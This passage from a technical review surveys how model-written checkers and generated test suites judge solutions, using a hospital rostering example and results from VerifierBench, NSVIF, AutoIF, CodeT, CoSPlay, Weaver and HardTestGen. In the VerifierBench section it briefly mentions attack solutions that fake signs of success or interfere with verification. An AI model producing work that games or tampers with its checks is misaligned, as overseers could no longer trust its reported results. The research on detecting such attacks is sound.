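The IFBench checker depends less on extraction, because it can count words or paragraphs directly in the text. It has more than thirty rules in one function, so the number of functions is a poor measure of a checker's complexity. According to one of its comments, the benchmark's evaluator fails bullet points in bold, and the checker rejects them too. It therefore reproduces a quirk of the oracle, as the hospital's checker would if the managers' labels contained one.

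For the hospital, extraction would mean turning a written roster into a list of names, dates and times. If the model misses a late shift, the rest test will pass a roster that breaks the rule. The hospital could avoid this by having the generator produce rosters in a fixed format that ordinary code can read. If that isn't possible, the hospital should check a sample of the extracted lists by hand, separately from the final verdicts, to find out whether errors come from the extraction or the rules.

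The LiveCodeBench checker also looks for phrases such as "maybe" and "let's try" in the code. These phrases help to predict the labels, perhaps because GPT-4.1 writes them when it is struggling, but no programming problem forbids them. A verifier is over-specified when it requires something that the task does not. Labelled examples can cause this if an irrelevant feature happens to accompany mistakes, but they can also reveal it, as the roster with three nurses did.

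### Checkers written from the instruction alone

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has no labels. They gave an agent, a model that can use tools, the same instruction and environment it would receive to solve a task, but had it write an executable checker for the task instead. The agent could test drafts on solutions it made up, but never saw the reference solution or the hidden test cases.

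The benchmark contains 222 tasks of three kinds. In 95 tasks, the checker judges whether the right functions were called with the right arguments. In 80, it judges interactions with an environment or their result, such as whether an order has changed as requested. The remaining 47 require a fix to real software. This setup is more demanding than AutoPyVerifier's in one respect, because each task needs its own checker, whereas one set of AutoPyVerifier functions serves a whole benchmark.

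The hidden suite has 4,993 candidate solutions, 1,566 of them correct. The correct ones include one reference solution per task, 840 cosmetic variants, and 504 that reach the goal by a different implementation or route. Most of the wrong ones are ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or near misses. The other 798 are attacks that exploit gaps in checking, fake signs of success, or interfere with verification.

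Yin and colleagues also had to verify the benchmarks' own checkers. They ran each one on all the test cases, repeated the runs, and deliberately broke individual checks to see whether the test suite detected the change. They discarded 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults in the source material. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Checkers that developers already use as oracles can therefore contain serious mistakes too.

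Nineteen models wrote checkers using the same agent software, Pi. The overall score is the percentage of correct solutions accepted (TPR) plus the percentage of wrong solutions rejected, minus 100. This equals Youden's J in percentage points when every run gives a verdict. Crashes and timeouts lower the score. The table shows six of the models.

| Model writing the checkers | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Overall score | Attacks accepted |
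|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 | 13.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Averaged over the models, the checkers accepted 79.2% of correct solutions to function-calling tasks, 40.2% of correct software fixes, and 27.7% of correct solutions in tasks about interactions and their results. Changing the agent software had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 with Claude Code, the best of any combination tested, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 with Codex.

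Resistance to attack is a poor measure of a checker's quality here, because a checker that rejects everything also resists every attack. On the software tasks, checkers from 17 of the models accepted no attacks, to the reported precision, but their overall scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

Many of the checkers rejected every test case for their task. In records for nine of the models, these checkers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of wrongly rejected solutions. In a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra, using Pi at low reasoning effort, 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every test case and accounted for 551 of the 587 wrongly rejected solutions. The other 147 checkers wrongly rejected 36 of 1,015 correct solutions, or 3.5%.

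A single positive control per task, which needs only one label, would have exposed all 75 of those checkers. Yin and colleagues did not test this, and it would detect a bad checker but not repair it. If the hospital had a model write a new checker for every request, it would need a new correct roster each time to test it, which defeats the purpose. The hospital is better off with one checker that takes the request as input and serves many requests.

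### Why self-tests miss over-specification

To find out why the checkers were too strict, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected GPT-6 Astra checkers and the records of how the agent wrote them. They traced the rejections by 16 checkers, covering 12 tasks, to conditions that the tasks did not impose. They picked these cases to explain known failures, so the counts don't show how common each cause is.

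In one banking task, the checker rejected any solution that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list omitted a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them. In a shopping task, the checker identified office items by keywords that left out headphones, so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected valid orders.

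The agents' own tests didn't catch these mistakes. In eight of the 16 cases, the agent tested the checker only on solutions that its unjustified condition happened to allow. One checker for a bug in Django, a web framework, rejected any fix that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The agent's correct example changed a different file, so it passed. The checker rejected all four correct solutions in the hidden suite because each changed an `__init__.py` file.

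The agent needed a correct solution that differed from its first in some way the task allows. For a roster, this might mean adding a third nurse or writing the date as "14 March" instead of "14/03". More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and neither would tests with wrong solutions. A wrong fix might break a real requirement and also touch a forbidden file, and the checker would then reject it correctly but for a bad reason.

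In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its checker without ever seeing it accept a complete correct solution. The agent could run the environment only 20 times while writing each checker, and exploring the task counted toward that limit. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of agent runs that hit the limit from 4 to 77 out of 127 with Pi, and from 21 to 98 with Claude Code, but the overall scores hardly changed. An agent should therefore save some of its environment runs for testing the final version.

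Removing an unjustified condition from a checker does not always make it accept more wrong solutions. For the same Django bug, a checker written with Claude Code protected the test files but let a fix change other source files, then ran functional tests. It accepted all four correct fixes and, like the stricter checker, rejected all ten wrong ones.

*CP-SynC* (2026) also found that model-written checkers reject correct solutions, though less often than in VerifierBench. Its checkers were for constraint problems, which include rostering, and they rejected between 14.7% and 26% of reference solutions, depending on the model. When the models critiqued the reference formulations of the problems instead, they reported a nonexistent flaw in 28.3% to over 73% of the formulations. At least for these problems, running model-written checkers was safer than relying on the models' critiques.

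In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search source code for a type of bug. Only about 16% of the 4,360 failed attempts failed mainly because the checker was too strict and flagged too much correct code. Roughly a quarter ran out of budget, and 21% failed because the checker did not model the meaning of the code well enough. In some cases the agent planned to follow how a program runs but only matched patterns in its text. A further 3.6% failed because the checker was tied too closely to the one fix the agent had seen.

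### Splitting a request between code and a model

Some parts of a request are hard to express in code, and forcing them into code can produce another kind of unjustified condition. Using a model judge for everything loses the advantage of code on parts that are easy to count. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a verifier called NSVIF that splits the work between code and a model judge.

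NSVIF first has a model list the constraints in an instruction and write a logical formula for how they combine, such as "A and B, or else C". The model then classifies each constraint. For a "logic" constraint, such as a word count, it writes a Python check. For a "semantic" constraint, such as a cheerful tone, it writes a short prompt for a model judge. If a Python check crashes and the model can't repair it in a few attempts, the judge checks that constraint instead. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then combines the results into a verdict.

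For the hospital, the code would count nurses and consecutive nights. If the ward manager also asked that the note to staff sound apologetic about Christmas, a model would judge the note's tone.

The researchers tested NSVIF on VIFBench, a set of 820 pairs of instructions and outputs that they built for the purpose. The instructions are all English writing tasks with two to ten constraints, and 391 of the outputs satisfy their instructions. The table compares five verifiers that all use GPT-4.1, with rates computed from the published error counts.

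| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model judge with two examples | 99.5% | 80.9% | 0.19 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 55.8% | 9.6% | 0.46 |
| Three model roles that debate the verdict | 84.7% | 27.3% | 0.57 |
| NSVIF with a model checking every constraint | 87.5% | 18.9% | 0.69 |
| Full NSVIF | 95.4% | 5.4% | 0.90 |

The last two rows show the value of code most clearly, because both split up the instruction and combine the results with Z3. Writing code for the logic constraints cut the FPR from 18.9% to 5.4% and raised the TPR. One reason is that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate a word count instead of counting the words. However, the benchmark suits this method. Code can test eight of its ten constraint types, and the researchers chose tone and topic for the other two because people disagree about them less than about, say, clarity.

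NSVIF also uses a model to pass the output to the code, and this step caused all 23 of its false positives. When calling a check, GPT-4.1 altered the text instead of copying it, and the altered version satisfied the instruction. Using ordinary software to pass the original text should prevent this. Of the 18 false negatives, 12 came from the model misjudging tone or topic, and four came from Python checks that failed and fell back on the judge. In another, the model added a constraint that was not in the instruction, which is another case of over-specification.

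The split depends on a model that can tell which constraints belong in code. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, NSVIF accepted only 24.5% of correct outputs, and its F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the same model as a simple judge. GPT-4o mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 instructions it misclassified at least one. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by looking for the word "education". If a developer has only a weak model, a person should probably classify the constraints. This takes little time when the same kinds of constraint recur in every request, as they do in rosters.

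NSVIF uses no labels and takes its constraints from the instruction, so it would miss unstated rules such as the one on rest between shifts. The hospital could add its written criteria to every request before NSVIF splits it into constraints, but would still need the managers' labels to complete those criteria.

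## Agreement between checkers as a substitute for labels

The hospital has few labels, but it has thousands of unlabelled rosters, and a language model can write fifty checkers in an afternoon. Running all the checkers on these rosters takes little compute. If several checkers give the same verdict on a roster, the hospital could use that verdict as a label, though it may be wrong.

The case for using agreement between checkers in place of labels assumes that each checker does better than chance and that the checkers' mistakes are largely independent, so that one checker's mistake on a roster doesn't make another more likely to get that roster wrong. If both assumptions hold, agreement is evidence of correctness, because independent mistakes seldom fall on the same roster.

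Suppose two checkers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of rosters. If e is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ·e(1−e)

If two checkers are each wrong on 10% of rosters and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of rosters. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The independent pair agrees on 82% of rosters, and 1.2% of those shared verdicts are wrong. The correlated pair agrees on 91%, but 6.0% of those verdicts are wrong, so anyone who chose the pair that agrees more often would get the one whose shared verdicts are wrong more often.

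Adding more checkers may not help. Two checkers' errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if both checkers misread the same 1 in 19 rosters and each made independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. Any number of further checkers with the same misreading would still all be wrong on those rosters.

### Functions and tests that check each other

*Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2024) introduced AutoIF, a method that uses agreement to filter training data for instruction following. It starts from a small set of handwritten seed instructions, each with one constraint that a program can check, such as a length limit. A language model expands these into many more. For each instruction, the model writes several verification functions, which take a response and return true or false, and several test cases, which are sample responses with their expected verdicts.

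AutoIF runs every function on every test case. It keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions give the expected verdict, and keeps a function only if it gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases. It drops any instruction left without a function or a test case. These thresholds are lenient. A function that wrongly rejects responses of exactly 20 characters still passes every test case of any other length, so AutoIF probably keeps it.

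Functions and test cases can also agree but depart from the instruction. To catch this, AutoIF has the model read each function and write the instruction it seems to enforce, a step called back-translation. A separate classifier compares this back-translated instruction with the original, and AutoIF discards the original if the two contradict. For example, if the instruction allows at most 20 characters, a function that requires at least 20 should fail this check.

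AutoIF then attaches the surviving instructions to real user queries. The model writes responses, and AutoIF keeps those that more than half of the functions accept. Developers can train a model directly on these responses, or train it to prefer passing responses to failing ones.

The IFEval benchmark uses about 500 prompts to test whether models follow 25 types of checkable instruction. On its looser scoring, Llama 3 70B followed 88.8% of instructions before training on data it had generated and filtered itself, and 90.4% after. Qwen2 72B improved from 86.9% to 88.0% in the same way. Qwen2 7B improved from 53.4% to 57.9% when supervised by the 72B model, and to 69.4% when supervised by GPT-4.

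Most of the 7B model's gain under the 72B supervisor came from the filters. Without filtering, it reached only about 54.1%. Removing the cross-check between functions and test cases lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing back-translation lowered it by 1.7. Dong and colleagues' results are good evidence that filtering by agreement improves training data. But benchmark scores for the trained models don't measure the functions' TPR or FPR, which would require comparing the functions against an oracle.

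None of the filters would catch a misreading that all the functions and test cases share. Suppose a hospital bars staff from working more than three nights in a week. The managers mean any seven consecutive days, but the model interprets "a week" as Monday to Sunday. It writes five functions that count nights per calendar week, along with five test cases. In one test case, a nurse works every night from Friday to the following Wednesday, and the expected verdict is "accept" because three of those nights fall in each calendar week.

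Every function passes every test case. Back-translation gives something like "no nurse works more than three nights in a week", which matches the rule almost word for word. Even if the model wrote "calendar week", the classifier would probably not call that a contradiction. The functions then all accept a roster with six nights in a row across two calendar weeks, which any manager would reject.

### Counting the programs that behave alike

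*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) chooses among model-written programs when there is no trusted reference program to show which tests are right. A model writes, say, 100 programs for a problem, and the same model writes tests, each an input with an expected output. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns a program from the highest-scoring group.

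Group size matters in this score because correct programs all behave alike, and CodeT assumes that two wrong programs will rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance. CodeT also assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently of each other.

In one problem, a program had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The largest group had 61 correct programs that passed 218 tests. Another group had 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests. Counting tests alone would have favored the wrong group, but CodeT ranked the correct group first, with scores of 13,298 and 6,780. However, 30 programs made the same mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that wrong programs are diverse.

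On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a random program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was correct 47.0% of the time, and CodeT's choice was correct 65.8% of the time. Grouping programs by their outputs and ignoring the expected answers gave 55.1%, so the expected answers helped. But at least one of the 100 programs was correct on 92.1% of problems, so CodeT still chose a wrong program on many problems where a correct one was available. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

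Chen and colleagues also looked at the failures of a weaker model, code-cushman-001. On 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote a correct program but a wrong one ranked higher. They blamed about 20% of these cases on causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest on the model's failure to understand the problem. One description contained "sum(first index value, last index value)", which meant adding the first value to the last. Four programs that added up every value in the list outranked three that correctly added only those two.

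Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's rule to decide which generated tests to keep, which is closer to what the hospital needs.

### Repairing programs and tests from one matrix

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pass-fail results as CodeT, but to repair the programs and tests, which CodeT leaves unchanged. A model lists possible solutions to a problem and the ways each could go wrong, and the system uses these to write test inputs, along with some random ones. The model answers each input four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers match. It then runs 16 programs on 16 tests and carries out up to five rounds of repairs.

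The hospital could treat candidate checkers as the programs, and short rosters with expected verdicts as the tests. The invented matrix below is for the rule that nobody works more than three nights in a row. Each test is one nurse's pattern, where N is a night shift and a dash is a night off. A 1 means the checker gave the expected verdict.

| Checker | NNNN: reject | NNN: accept | NN–NN: accept | NN–N–N: reject | –N–: accept | Tests passed |
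|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C (rejects three in a row) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D (rejects more than three in total) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E (crashes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkers that pass | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | |

The test NN–N–N has the wrong expected verdict because the model that wrote it made the same mistake as checker D. D therefore ties with A and B on the number of tests passed, but CodeT would give A and B a score of 2 × 4 = 8 and D a score of 4.

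CoSPlay starts each round by replacing any program that fails every test, so it replaces E. Suppose the new checker, F, is correct. CoSPlay then finds the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving out tests that none pass. This is NN–N–N, which only D passes. CoSPlay shows the model this test and D's code and asks for a different test that avoids the same suspicious agreement. Suppose the model writes N–N–N–N with the verdict "accept", and D fails it.

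Then the system picks the test with the most support short of unanimity and repairs the programs that fail it. Three tests now tie with four passes out of five. If the system picks NNN, it gives the model C's code, the test and C's actual verdict, and the model corrects C. Finally, the system replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, because they no longer distinguish the programs. The system keeps NN–NN and can use it to repair D in the next round.

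The outcome depends on the correct checkers being in the majority. If four of the five checkers had counted nights in total, NN–NN would have had the least support, and CoSPlay would have replaced it even though its verdict is correct. If all five had done so, the test would have had no support, and CoSPlay would have removed it in the last step. The same would happen to a test that correctly rejected six nights from Friday to Wednesday if every checker counted by calendar week. CoSPlay can therefore remove the tests that would expose a shared misreading.

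Hu and colleagues work out when the number of tests passed is a good sign. In their model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability ε₁ and a wrong test with probability ε₂. Correct programs then pass more tests on average if the share of tests that are correct exceeds

ε₂ / (1 − ε₁ + ε₂)

If wrong programs pass half of the correct tests and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the tests have to be correct for correct programs to pass more tests on average than wrong programs do. If wrong programs pass 10% of the wrong tests, about 17% have to be correct. So the tests can do better than chance even when most of them are wrong, but only if wrong programs rarely make the mistakes built into wrong tests. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends partly on the second.

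Checkers need much better tests than this. A program that returns a number has many possible wrong answers, but a checker has only one wrong verdict for each roster. A checker that misjudges a roster therefore always passes a test that has the wrong verdict for that roster. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the test writer's, ε₂ equals 1 − ε₁ and the threshold is exactly one half, so more than half of the expected verdicts have to be right. The share has to be higher still if the mistakes are correlated.

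The table shows CoSPlay's results averaged over four sets of programming problems, with 1,345 problems in all. "Best of 16" means choosing the program that passed the most of the model's own tests. The CURE models had already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known correct tests.

| Model | Solved, best of 16 | Solved, CodeT | Solved, CoSPlay | Correct tests, before → after | Correct programs, before → after |
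|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 22.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% → 78.3% | 19.0% → 23.3% |
| CURE-7B | 32.9% | – | 38.6% | 54.9% → 78.3% | 22.5% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 33.2% | 34.3% | 42.0% | 32.4% → 77.6% | 23.9% → 30.8% |
| CURE-14B | 41.8% | – | 46.2% | 82.4% → 80.1% | 30.1% → 36.0% |

CoSPlay solved many more problems than CodeT, though it also used much more computation. With CoSPlay, the smaller Qwen model matched CURE-7B without any labels. The tests improved far more than the programs. On the Codeforces problems, 85.0% of the smaller model's final tests were correct, but it solved only 16.8% of the problems. A test can have the right answer and still be too easy to catch a wrong program. Keeping only inputs on which the model's answers agree probably favours easy tests.

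### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of agreement

The methods so far weight all votes equally or nearly equally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that their best and worst verifiers could differ by more than 30 points in how often they picked a correct answer, so weighting them equally wastes information. Their method, Weaver, uses weak supervision, a set of statistical techniques that combine unreliable sources of labels and estimate how reliable each source is, using few or no true labels.

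Weaver combines model judges, which vote yes or no, with reward models, which give scores on different scales. It rescales each verifier's scores to between 0 and 1 and uses a threshold to turn them into votes. It then drops verifiers that accept too few or too many responses. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, for instance, it drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80%. On GPQA, Weaver chose a correct answer for 72.7% of questions with this filtering and 52.0% without it.

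The next step treats each response's correctness as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but that nobody observes. Weaver assumes conditional independence. Among correct responses, one verifier's vote gives no information about another's, and the same is true among wrong responses. If p is the share of responses that are correct, then for any two verifiers i and j

P(i accepts) = p·TPRᵢ + (1−p)·FPRᵢ

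P(i and j both accept) = p·TPRᵢ·TPRⱼ + (1−p)·FPRᵢ·FPRⱼ

The left-hand sides come from counting votes, and p comes from a few labels. Weaver searches for the TPRs and FPRs that best fit all these equations. It can then compute the odds that a response is correct by starting with p/(1−p) and multiplying by TPR/FPR for each verifier that accepts and by (1−TPR)/(1−FPR) for each one that rejects.

Some algebra shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. The covariance between two verifiers' votes, which is how much more often both accept than chance predicts, works out as

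cᵢⱼ = p(1−p)·Jᵢ·Jⱼ

where J is Youden's J. Two verifiers can only agree more often than chance, under this assumption, by both tracking the truth. With three verifiers, the three covariances are enough to find each J, since J₁² = c₁₂·c₁₃ / (p(1−p)·c₂₃). The square leaves the sign open. If every verifier were worse than chance by the same amount, the votes would show the same covariances. This is why Weaver has to assume that most of its verifiers are better than chance.

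If two checkers share errors, the method wrongly attributes some of their extra agreement to accuracy. In the invented example below, 30% of rosters are correct. The last column shows the equations' results if the errors of checkers 1 and 2 correlate at 0.25, both among correct rosters and among wrong ones.

| Checker | TPR | FPR | True J | Estimated J, independent errors | Estimated J, correlated errors |
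|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The estimates are too high for the correlated pair and too low for the only checker with independent errors. With three checkers, the equations also fit perfectly in both cases, so the hospital could not tell from the votes that anything was wrong.

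In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 responses to each question and 33 verifiers voted on them. Averaged over MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of exam questions, the first response was correct 68.4% of the time. Choosing the most common answer gave 72.2%, Weaver gave 87.7%, and a perfect verifier would have given 91.9%. Weaver's figure measures how well it picks one response out of 100, so it doesn't show how often Weaver would be right to accept a response judged on its own.

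Weaver still needs labels to estimate p and set the thresholds. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Labelling more than 5% did not improve accuracy further. Weaver uses labels efficiently, since an ordinary logistic regression trained on 1% of the data reached only 55.9% on GPQA, against 67.1% for Weaver.

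The 1% amounts to 5 to 10 questions with 100 responses each, so an answer key could turn them into as many as 1,000 labels. The hospital has no answer key, so its managers would have to judge each roster. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also excluded reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, which takes further labels. A developer in a new domain would have to find another way to weed out bad verifiers.

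Their evidence on independence is mixed. They report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the verifiers' scores and take this as a sign of diversity. But the independence premise concerns errors, and two good verifiers with independent errors would still have correlated scores because both track the truth. They also found that adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which they attribute to biases that verifiers share on hard examples.

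### How often checkers share errors

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if failures were independent.

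Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

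*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after adjusting for their accuracy. It found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. So as models improve, they more easily meet the premise that checkers do better than chance, but the premise that their errors are independent seems to become less realistic.

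Repeated critiques from one model, or from a small pool of judges, are unlikely to have independent errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a majority vote over nine calls barely improved on a single call for MATH-500. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have accepted more than 99.9% of correct answers. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, as should having a person write some of the tests.

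The hospital can check for correlated errors on its development split. If two checkers each get 20 of 200 labelled rosters wrong, they should share about 2 mistakes if their errors are independent, and 11 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. To find a misreading that all its checkers share, the hospital also has to label some rosters on which they all agree. If 6% of these unanimous verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 98% chance of including at least one error. A manager could see what the checkers had misunderstood from a single roster with six nights from Friday to Wednesday.

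## Generated test suites for code

A test for a program consists of an input and the output a correct program would give. CodeT and CoSPlay have a language model guess both, then use agreement between programs to decide which guesses to trust. Most programming contest problems allow a better method because they come with human-written programs, usually ones that an online judge has accepted. A developer can run these reference programs on a new input to get the right output, so the model only has to supply inputs.

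### Valid inputs, revealing inputs and right outputs

A good test's input must be valid, meaning that the task allows it, and revealing, meaning that at least some wrong programs fail on it. The expected output must also be correct.

Invalid inputs cause false negatives, because a correct program may do anything on inputs the task rules out. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried a fuzzer, a tool that feeds programs random and unexpected inputs, on 53 programs for contest problems. Only 30% of the correct programs passed the fuzzer's tests, mainly because many of its inputs broke the rules of the problem. With tests generated by their own method, HardTestGen, 87% passed.

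Inputs that are valid but easy cause false positives. A wrong expected output can cause both false positives and false negatives, since it accepts any program that makes the same mistake and rejects correct programs.

Models seem to find it harder to get a test's expected output right than to find an input that reveals a fault. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem and a faulty program, asked for a test input and its expected output, and checked the output against a trusted program. GPT-4o's outputs were right 34% of the time and GPT-4-turbo's 41%. When they trained a smaller model with a reward for revealing inputs, 63% of its inputs exposed the fault but only 45% of its outputs were right. Revealing inputs are often unusual cases, which makes their outputs harder to work out. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

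In a new domain, correct expected outputs are also the hardest part of a test to get by other means. Suppose the hospital wants to test a candidate roster checker. The input is a request and a roster, and the expected output is "accept" or "reject". Ordinary code can confirm that the roster is in the right format, and the hospital can find informative rosters by looking for ones on which candidate checkers disagree. But it has to ask a manager for the correct verdict, because a reference checker is what it is trying to build.

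### How HardTestGen builds a suite

HardTestGen shows how good generated tests can be when reference programs supply the expected outputs. It gives GPT-4o the problem and a reference program, and has it generate test inputs in several ways.

| Kind of input | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The inputs themselves, modelled on the samples in the problem | 10 |
| Range-based | A program that draws random inputs within the stated limits | 20 |
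| By output category | One generating program for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no" | 10 per category |
| Aimed at faulty programs | One generating program for each way a faulty solution might fail | 10 per kind of failure |

The direct inputs are short, so they seldom catch programs that are too slow. Range-based inputs can be as large as the problem allows. But if a problem has yes-or-no answers, nearly all of these random inputs may have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass. For such problems, HardTestGen instead uses a separate generator for each category of answer.

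For the last kind, the model describes several naive or careless solutions, works out when they would fail, and writes generators for those situations. In one problem, a program receives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and must find the longest run of moves to the right that never goes uphill. A naive program counts the moves separately from every square. With random heights, each run ends after a step or two, so the naive program finishes quickly and passes. HardTestGen also generates heights that fall steadily from left to right, which make the naive program exceed the time limit.

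The model also writes an input validator, a program that checks each input against the problem's constraints, and HardTestGen drops any input that fails. The prompt lets the model skip constraints that would take too long or too much code to check, so some invalid inputs can get through.

To get the outputs, HardTestGen runs up to eight human-written reference programs on every input. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the outputs on which they agree. Because different people wrote the programs, their errors are more likely to be independent than errors in samples from one model, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs gives reason not to assume independence.

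Comparing outputs as text works for most problems, but 25.4% need a special output judge, which the model also writes. For example, one problem requires T divided by X to within 0.001. HardTestGen's judge accepts any number within that tolerance, whereas TACO, an earlier dataset of contest problems, compares text and rejects a correct program that prints ten decimal places. Other problems have many right answers, and for some of these the judge can check an answer without a reference output.

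A special judge is an executable checker written by a model, so it can be over-specified like any other such checker. A program that writes rosters would always need a special judge, because a request usually has many correct rosters. If the hospital used HardTestGen on such a program, the special judge would have to be the roster checker that the hospital doesn't have.

Even with reference programs, the method produced suites for only 26,600 of 32,500 problems and cost about $0.23 per problem. In 6.6% of cases, all the reference programs were wrong. In another 5.9%, the agreement rule left no outputs, and in 3.7% the model produced no valid inputs.

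### What the suites catch and what they reject

He et al. tested the suites on programs that three models wrote for 1,253 problems. They used official tests or an online judge to determine whether each program was actually correct. The table gives precision and true positive rate (TPR) for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the three models. Level 1 problems are suitable for beginners.

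| Test suite | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.4% / 79.5% | 76.0% / 80.9% | 53.8% / 65.5% | 17.8% / 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 92.6% / 92.7% | 63.9% / 85.7% | 39.3% / 65.6% | 10.8% / 100% |
| HardTestGen, direct inputs only | 88.3% / 98.7% | 44.4% / 99.3% | 29.0% / 76.2% | 8.0% / 95.0% |
| With range-based or category inputs | 95.0% / 98.3% | 53.2% / 99.3% | 62.8% / 75.4% | 47.7% / 95.0% |
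| Full suite | 95.2% / 98.0% | 95.0% / 98.3% | 70.8% / 75.4% | 55.9% / 95.0% |

On the hardest problems, precision was 7.97% with direct inputs, 17.83% with TACO's tests and 55.88% with the full suite. Most of that gain came from the range-based and category inputs, while on level 2 problems the gain came from the inputs aimed at faulty programs.

The percentages for the hardest problems are consistent with a sample containing only about 20 correct programs. In that case, the full suite would have accepted 19 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, while the direct inputs would have accepted 19 correct programs and about 219 wrong ones. The drop in false positives is too large to be chance, but the TPR of 95% depends on the rejection of a single correct program, and the precision could easily be off by ten points. The full suite's precision was 82.4% on GPT-4o's programs at the same level. A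 higher share of correct programs among them would explain at least part of the difference in precision.

The TPR at level 3 is worryingly low. The full suite accepted 87.8% of the correct programs on AtCoder but only 55.6% on Codeforces. The Codeforces rate was also 55.6% with the direct inputs alone. Those inputs are too short to make a program time out, so slow execution is an unlikely explanation. Invalid inputs or faulty output judges are more plausible.

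The full suite was less impressive on programs written by people. Across 800 Codeforces problems, its average precision was 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, though its TPR was 93.0% against TACO's 80.8%. He et al. point out that 14.9% of the wrong human programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 30.0% of the models' wrong programs, so there are fewer errors that large inputs can expose.

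These comparisons also show that established test suites reject many correct programs. TACO's tests rejected about a quarter of those GPT-4o wrote. Established suites also accept many wrong programs. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another dataset of programming problems, are wrong.

A better model can write better tests. On 500 AtCoder problems, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet raised precision at level 4 from 84.2% to 93.2%, while the true positive rate fell from 98.0% to 96.9%.

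### Training with the generated tests

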